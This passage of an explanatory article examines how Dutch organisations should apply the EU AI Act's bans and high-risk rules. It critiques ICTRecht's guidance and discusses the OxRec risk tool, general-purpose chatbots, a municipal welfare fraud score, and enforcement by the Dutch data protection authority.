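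ICTRecht's guides explain none of these conditions. Its cheat sheet mentions biometrics only as a high-risk area, in the ban on live identification, and under transparency, where it advises organisations to inform people, provided the use is allowed. That caveat is correct, but the guides do not explain when biometric categorisation is allowed.

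## How to check systems already in use

Some clients ask ICTRecht whether every algorithm now falls under the AI Act. In its factsheet, ICTRecht advises them to check first whether the software is an AI system. If it is, they should check whether it carries out a banned practice, and then whether it is high-risk or brings transparency duties.

ICTRecht assumes that an organisation already knows what software it runs. *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen*, a Dutch government guide by van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues (2025), explains how to list that software first. They want the list to include every algorithm and automated decision, whether or not anyone calls it AI, because the Act's definition may differ from the organisation's own. They suggest starting with existing records, such as the government's algorithm register, the GDPR record of data processing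 and software contracts, and then asking the IT, procurement and privacy staff what is missing. This can take several months. Once they know that a system is AI, they check for bans first, as ICTRecht does. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the central government asked its ministries about banned practices and expected answers by the end of January 2025, days before the bans took effect.

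For each system, the guide recommends recording at least its name, purpose, supplier and status, the process it belongs to, and whether the organisation developed it or only uses it. It would be wise to add which data go into the system and what happens to people as a result, because several bans depend on those facts. The supplier's manual won't always contain them. The manual helps determine whether a system is high-risk, which depends largely on the use the provider intended, but the bans also cover how an organisation actually uses a system.

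### Where the if-then test stops working

ICTRecht's test is whether people wrote the rules or the software worked them out. This is easy to apply to a payroll program or a spam filter that learned from millions of emails. It is much harder to apply to software that scores people, because often a person chose the questions and a computer calculated how much each answer should count.

*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) discusses OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service uses to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, partly to advise judges. In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded that OxRec is an AI system, but that three other tools the service uses to assess male sex offenders are not.

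OxRec was built with Cox regression, a method from the 1970s for estimating patients' chances of survival. In its standard form, the model is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ)

Here h(t) is a person's risk of reoffending at time t, h₀(t) is a baseline risk, and each x is a characteristic such as age or the number of previous convictions. People choose the characteristics, and the software then finds the weights (each β) that best fit the data. For OxRec, the data were the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The weights then stay fixed, and the tool applies the same formula to everybody.

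To a probation officer, OxRec looks like a fixed set of rules. The inspectorate looked at how the developers had made those rules and reasoned that learning weights from past cases is machine learning. ICTRecht's test probably leads to the same conclusion, since the software worked out part of the rule itself.

Bijlsma and colleagues hesitate to call OxRec an AI system because its Cox regression estimated only the weights from data. In Cox regression, a person decides in advance how the characteristics combine, whereas a neural network can learn from data that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court that set a higher bar for "inferring" could leave OxRec outside the Act. But some spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists readily call those machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that statistics and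 machine learning do not differ in principle, and that the label depends partly on who is using the method and for what.

Bijlsma and colleagues are also not convinced by the inspectorate's reason for excluding the other three tools. The inspectorate excluded them because people had devised the calculation rules, but those rules also rest on statistical research. The exception for human-written rules seems to them to be meant for much simpler software, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month. Reading the Act's definition of an AI system broadly could turn it into a law on statistics that affects everyday work in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow reading would leave people without the Act's protection against scores that can affect their freedom. Only the Court of Justice can settle how broadly the definition applies.

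For now, an organisation should ask where the software's weights came from. If people chose them and can explain why, ICTRecht's exemption is fairly safe. If a computer calculated them from data, it is better to treat the software as AI and check it against the bans, because checking a harmless tool takes little effort and a mistaken exemption can leave a banned system running for years.

### No grace period for banned systems

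ICTRecht writes that an organisation must immediately switch off a system that carries out a banned practice, because the bans have no transition period. Article 111 of the Act supports this. It treats existing high-risk systems more leniently, but expressly keeps the start date that Article 113 sets for the bans.

"Switch off" is slightly stricter than the law. Article 5 bans particular practices, so an organisation may keep a system if it can remove the part that breaks the ban. A call centre whose software detects anger in its employees' voices can disable that function and keep recording calls. It must stop the analysis before it redesigns the software.

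ICTRecht says that the requirements apply to existing high-risk systems only after the first "substantial modification" since 2 August 2026. The principle is right, but the date has changed. According to *brAInfood*, a Flemish timeline from Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, the Digital Omnibus has moved the start of the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

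Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, so ICTRecht is also mistaken that the Act has no formal definition. Article 111 uses the phrase "significant changes in their designs", which is equivalent in substance according to the preamble. The firm's rule of thumb is whether the market would regard the change as version 3.0 or merely 2.3. That is a useful first guess, but a minor update can still give a system a new purpose.

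More seriously, the factsheet does not mention that Article 111 requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. A municipality that relied on the factsheet might think it could avoid the requirements indefinitely by leaving its software unchanged.

Neither a supplier's assurance nor an open-source licence exempts a system from a ban. A supplier can explain how its software works, but it may not know which data a customer has connected to it or what happens to people with a high score. An organisation should ask for the supplier's assurance in writing and still do its own check.

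### What to check when staff use a chatbot

ICTRecht argues that general-purpose AI has no specific use to test against the bans, and illustrates this by asking whether ChatGPT becomes a recruitment system because it can assess a CV. The Amsterdam lawyer de Weerd (2025) also concludes that general-purpose systems should normally fall outside Article 5, but acknowledges that the wording could support the opposite view. The high-risk list refers to systems "intended" for certain uses, whereas Article 5 is based on what a system actually does.

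For several bans, including the one on emotion recognition, Article 5 forbids putting a system into service "for this specific purpose". The provider of a general chatbot could rely on those words, but they do not limit the ban on using a system. They therefore do not protect an employer who has the chatbot judge the emotions in employees' voices.

The European Commission's guidelines take the stricter view that providers may not market a system, including a general-purpose one, that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or to be used directly for a banned practice. Providers must build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

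De Weerd has three objections to this. The safeguards usually have to go into the underlying model, so the Commission is indirectly regulating models more strictly than the legislators intended. The maximum fine of 7% of turnover was meant for companies that deliberately build banned AI, not for those that are careless about safety. And providers can't tell which measures will be enough.

The last objection is the strongest, because a company facing such a fine should be able to find out what the law requires. The first is less persuasive, because the company behind a chatbot often controls the model too, and it can filter requests and answers in the application around it.

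The new ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material has since settled the matter for that practice. As Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij explains, it covers providers whose systems can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack adequate safeguards. The Commission can argue that the legislators have adopted its approach, while a provider can reply that the legislators would not have needed to spell this out if Article 5 already worked that way.

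An organisation that only uses a chatbot does not have to wait for the dispute about providers to be settled, because its own use falls under Article 5 in any case. It should check what its staff ask the chatbot to do, which data they give it and what they do with the answers. For instance, the ban on judging a candidate's enthusiasm from a video interview applies to chatbots as well as specialised software. If a benefits officer has a chatbot rank claimants by their social media posts, that may be social scoring. An organisation that offers a chatbot to the public should also test how it responds to vulnerable users, and repeat the test when the supplier adds features such as voice analysis.

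ICTRecht itself warns that an HR department can become the provider of a high-risk system by giving ChatGPT an extensive set of prompts and data for screening CVs. The department has then given the chatbot a specific purpose, which anyone can test against the bans. ICTRecht's position is therefore reasonable for a model that nobody has yet put to a particular use, but not for the tools that organisations build with it.

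### A fraud score from 2019

Suppose a municipality has used software since 2019 to calculate a fraud-risk score each month for everyone on welfare. Inspectors visit the people with the highest scores.

The municipality should first add the score to its list, along with the data the score uses and the consequences it has. The software may use more data than the welfare department realises, for instance because a supplier added a source years ago.

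Next, the municipality must find out whether officials or software made the rules. If officials decided that two missed appointments and a recent move lead to a visit, the score falls outside the Act under ICTRecht's test. If software calculated the weights from earlier fraud investigations, the score resembles OxRec and is probably AI. A points table that officials drew up from a statistical analysis is a doubtful case, and the municipality should treat it as AI too. Even a score outside the Act must comply with data protection and equality law.

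The most relevant ban is the one on social scoring. The score evaluates people over time, and the Commission's guidelines count extra inspections on suspicion of fraud as unfavourable treatment, so the municipality can't argue that home visits don't count. The data matter most. If the software compares reported income with payslips, the data come from a closely related context. If it uses social media posts or parking fines, the score may well be illegal. Van Ham and colleagues give a similar example of a banned system that collects social media data to decide whether someone receives unemployment benefit. Even with related data, the score can be illegal if the treatment is disproportionate, for example if one late form leads to years of home visits.

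The municipality should also check whether the ban on predicting crime applies, because serious benefit fraud can lead to prosecution. The ban can apply if the software uses only a profile, such as someone's age, neighbourhood and household, to predict that they will commit a criminal offence. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover predictions of purely administrative offences. An inspector's later review of the score is not necessarily enough, because the exception for software that supports human assessments applies only if those assessments are already based on facts linked to a crime.

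If either ban applies, the municipality must stop using the score immediately, even though it dates from 2019. Deleting the parking fines from the input is not enough, because the fines may have affected how the software set its other weights. The municipality would need to recalculate the weights without the fines and then check the new version.

If neither ban applies, the score is probably high-risk. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The municipality could object that its score only selects people for a visit and that an official decides about the benefit later. This argument is serious if the score plays no part in that decision, but weak if inspectors routinely use it to justify cutting payments. If the use does fall under Annex III, the municipality cannot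 rely on the exception for preparatory tasks, which, as ICTRecht rightly notes, does not apply to profiling. The exception for fraud detection does not apply either, because it concerns credit scoring rather than welfare.

Because the score is a high-risk system from before the deadline, the municipality can keep using it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, but no later than 2 August 2030. Recalculating all the weights after December 2027 could well count as such a change. The municipality would then also need a fundamental rights impact assessment, which ICTRecht says it may combine with the data protection assessment that the GDPR requires. The firm also sensibly advises that the officials who check the scores need the means to carry out a real review and the authority to overrule the software, even regularly.

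### Who supervises the bans in the Netherlands

The government plans to make the AP the municipality's supervisor. According to ICTRecht, supervisors will be able to enter premises, demand confidential information, order that a system be changed or withdrawn from the market, and impose fines. But *Uitkleedapps verboden in de EU, maar handhaving hapert* (Bos, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that parliament had not yet passed the implementing act. It also cites a German think tank's finding that nine in ten popular "undressing" sites were still accessible after the ban on them took effect.

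Money may be another obstacle. The AP will have 56.8 million euros in 2027, 3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). In November, a motion called for an inventory of what supervision of the AI Act requires (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*).

Monterie (2026) reports in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* that the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models and began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026. A chatbot's maker may therefore have to answer to the Commission, while an organisation that uses it for a banned practice will have to answer to a Dutch regulator.

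The AP does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 5 so far, but it can already use the GDPR to act against automated decisions. In August 2026 it fined Uber 825 million euros for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without properly informing the drivers, according to Monterie (2026), in *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op*. People affected by a banned system can also go to court themselves. According to the Commission's guidelines, the bans have direct effect, so someone on welfare could ask a Dutch judge to stop an illegal fraud score even before the AP receives its new powers.
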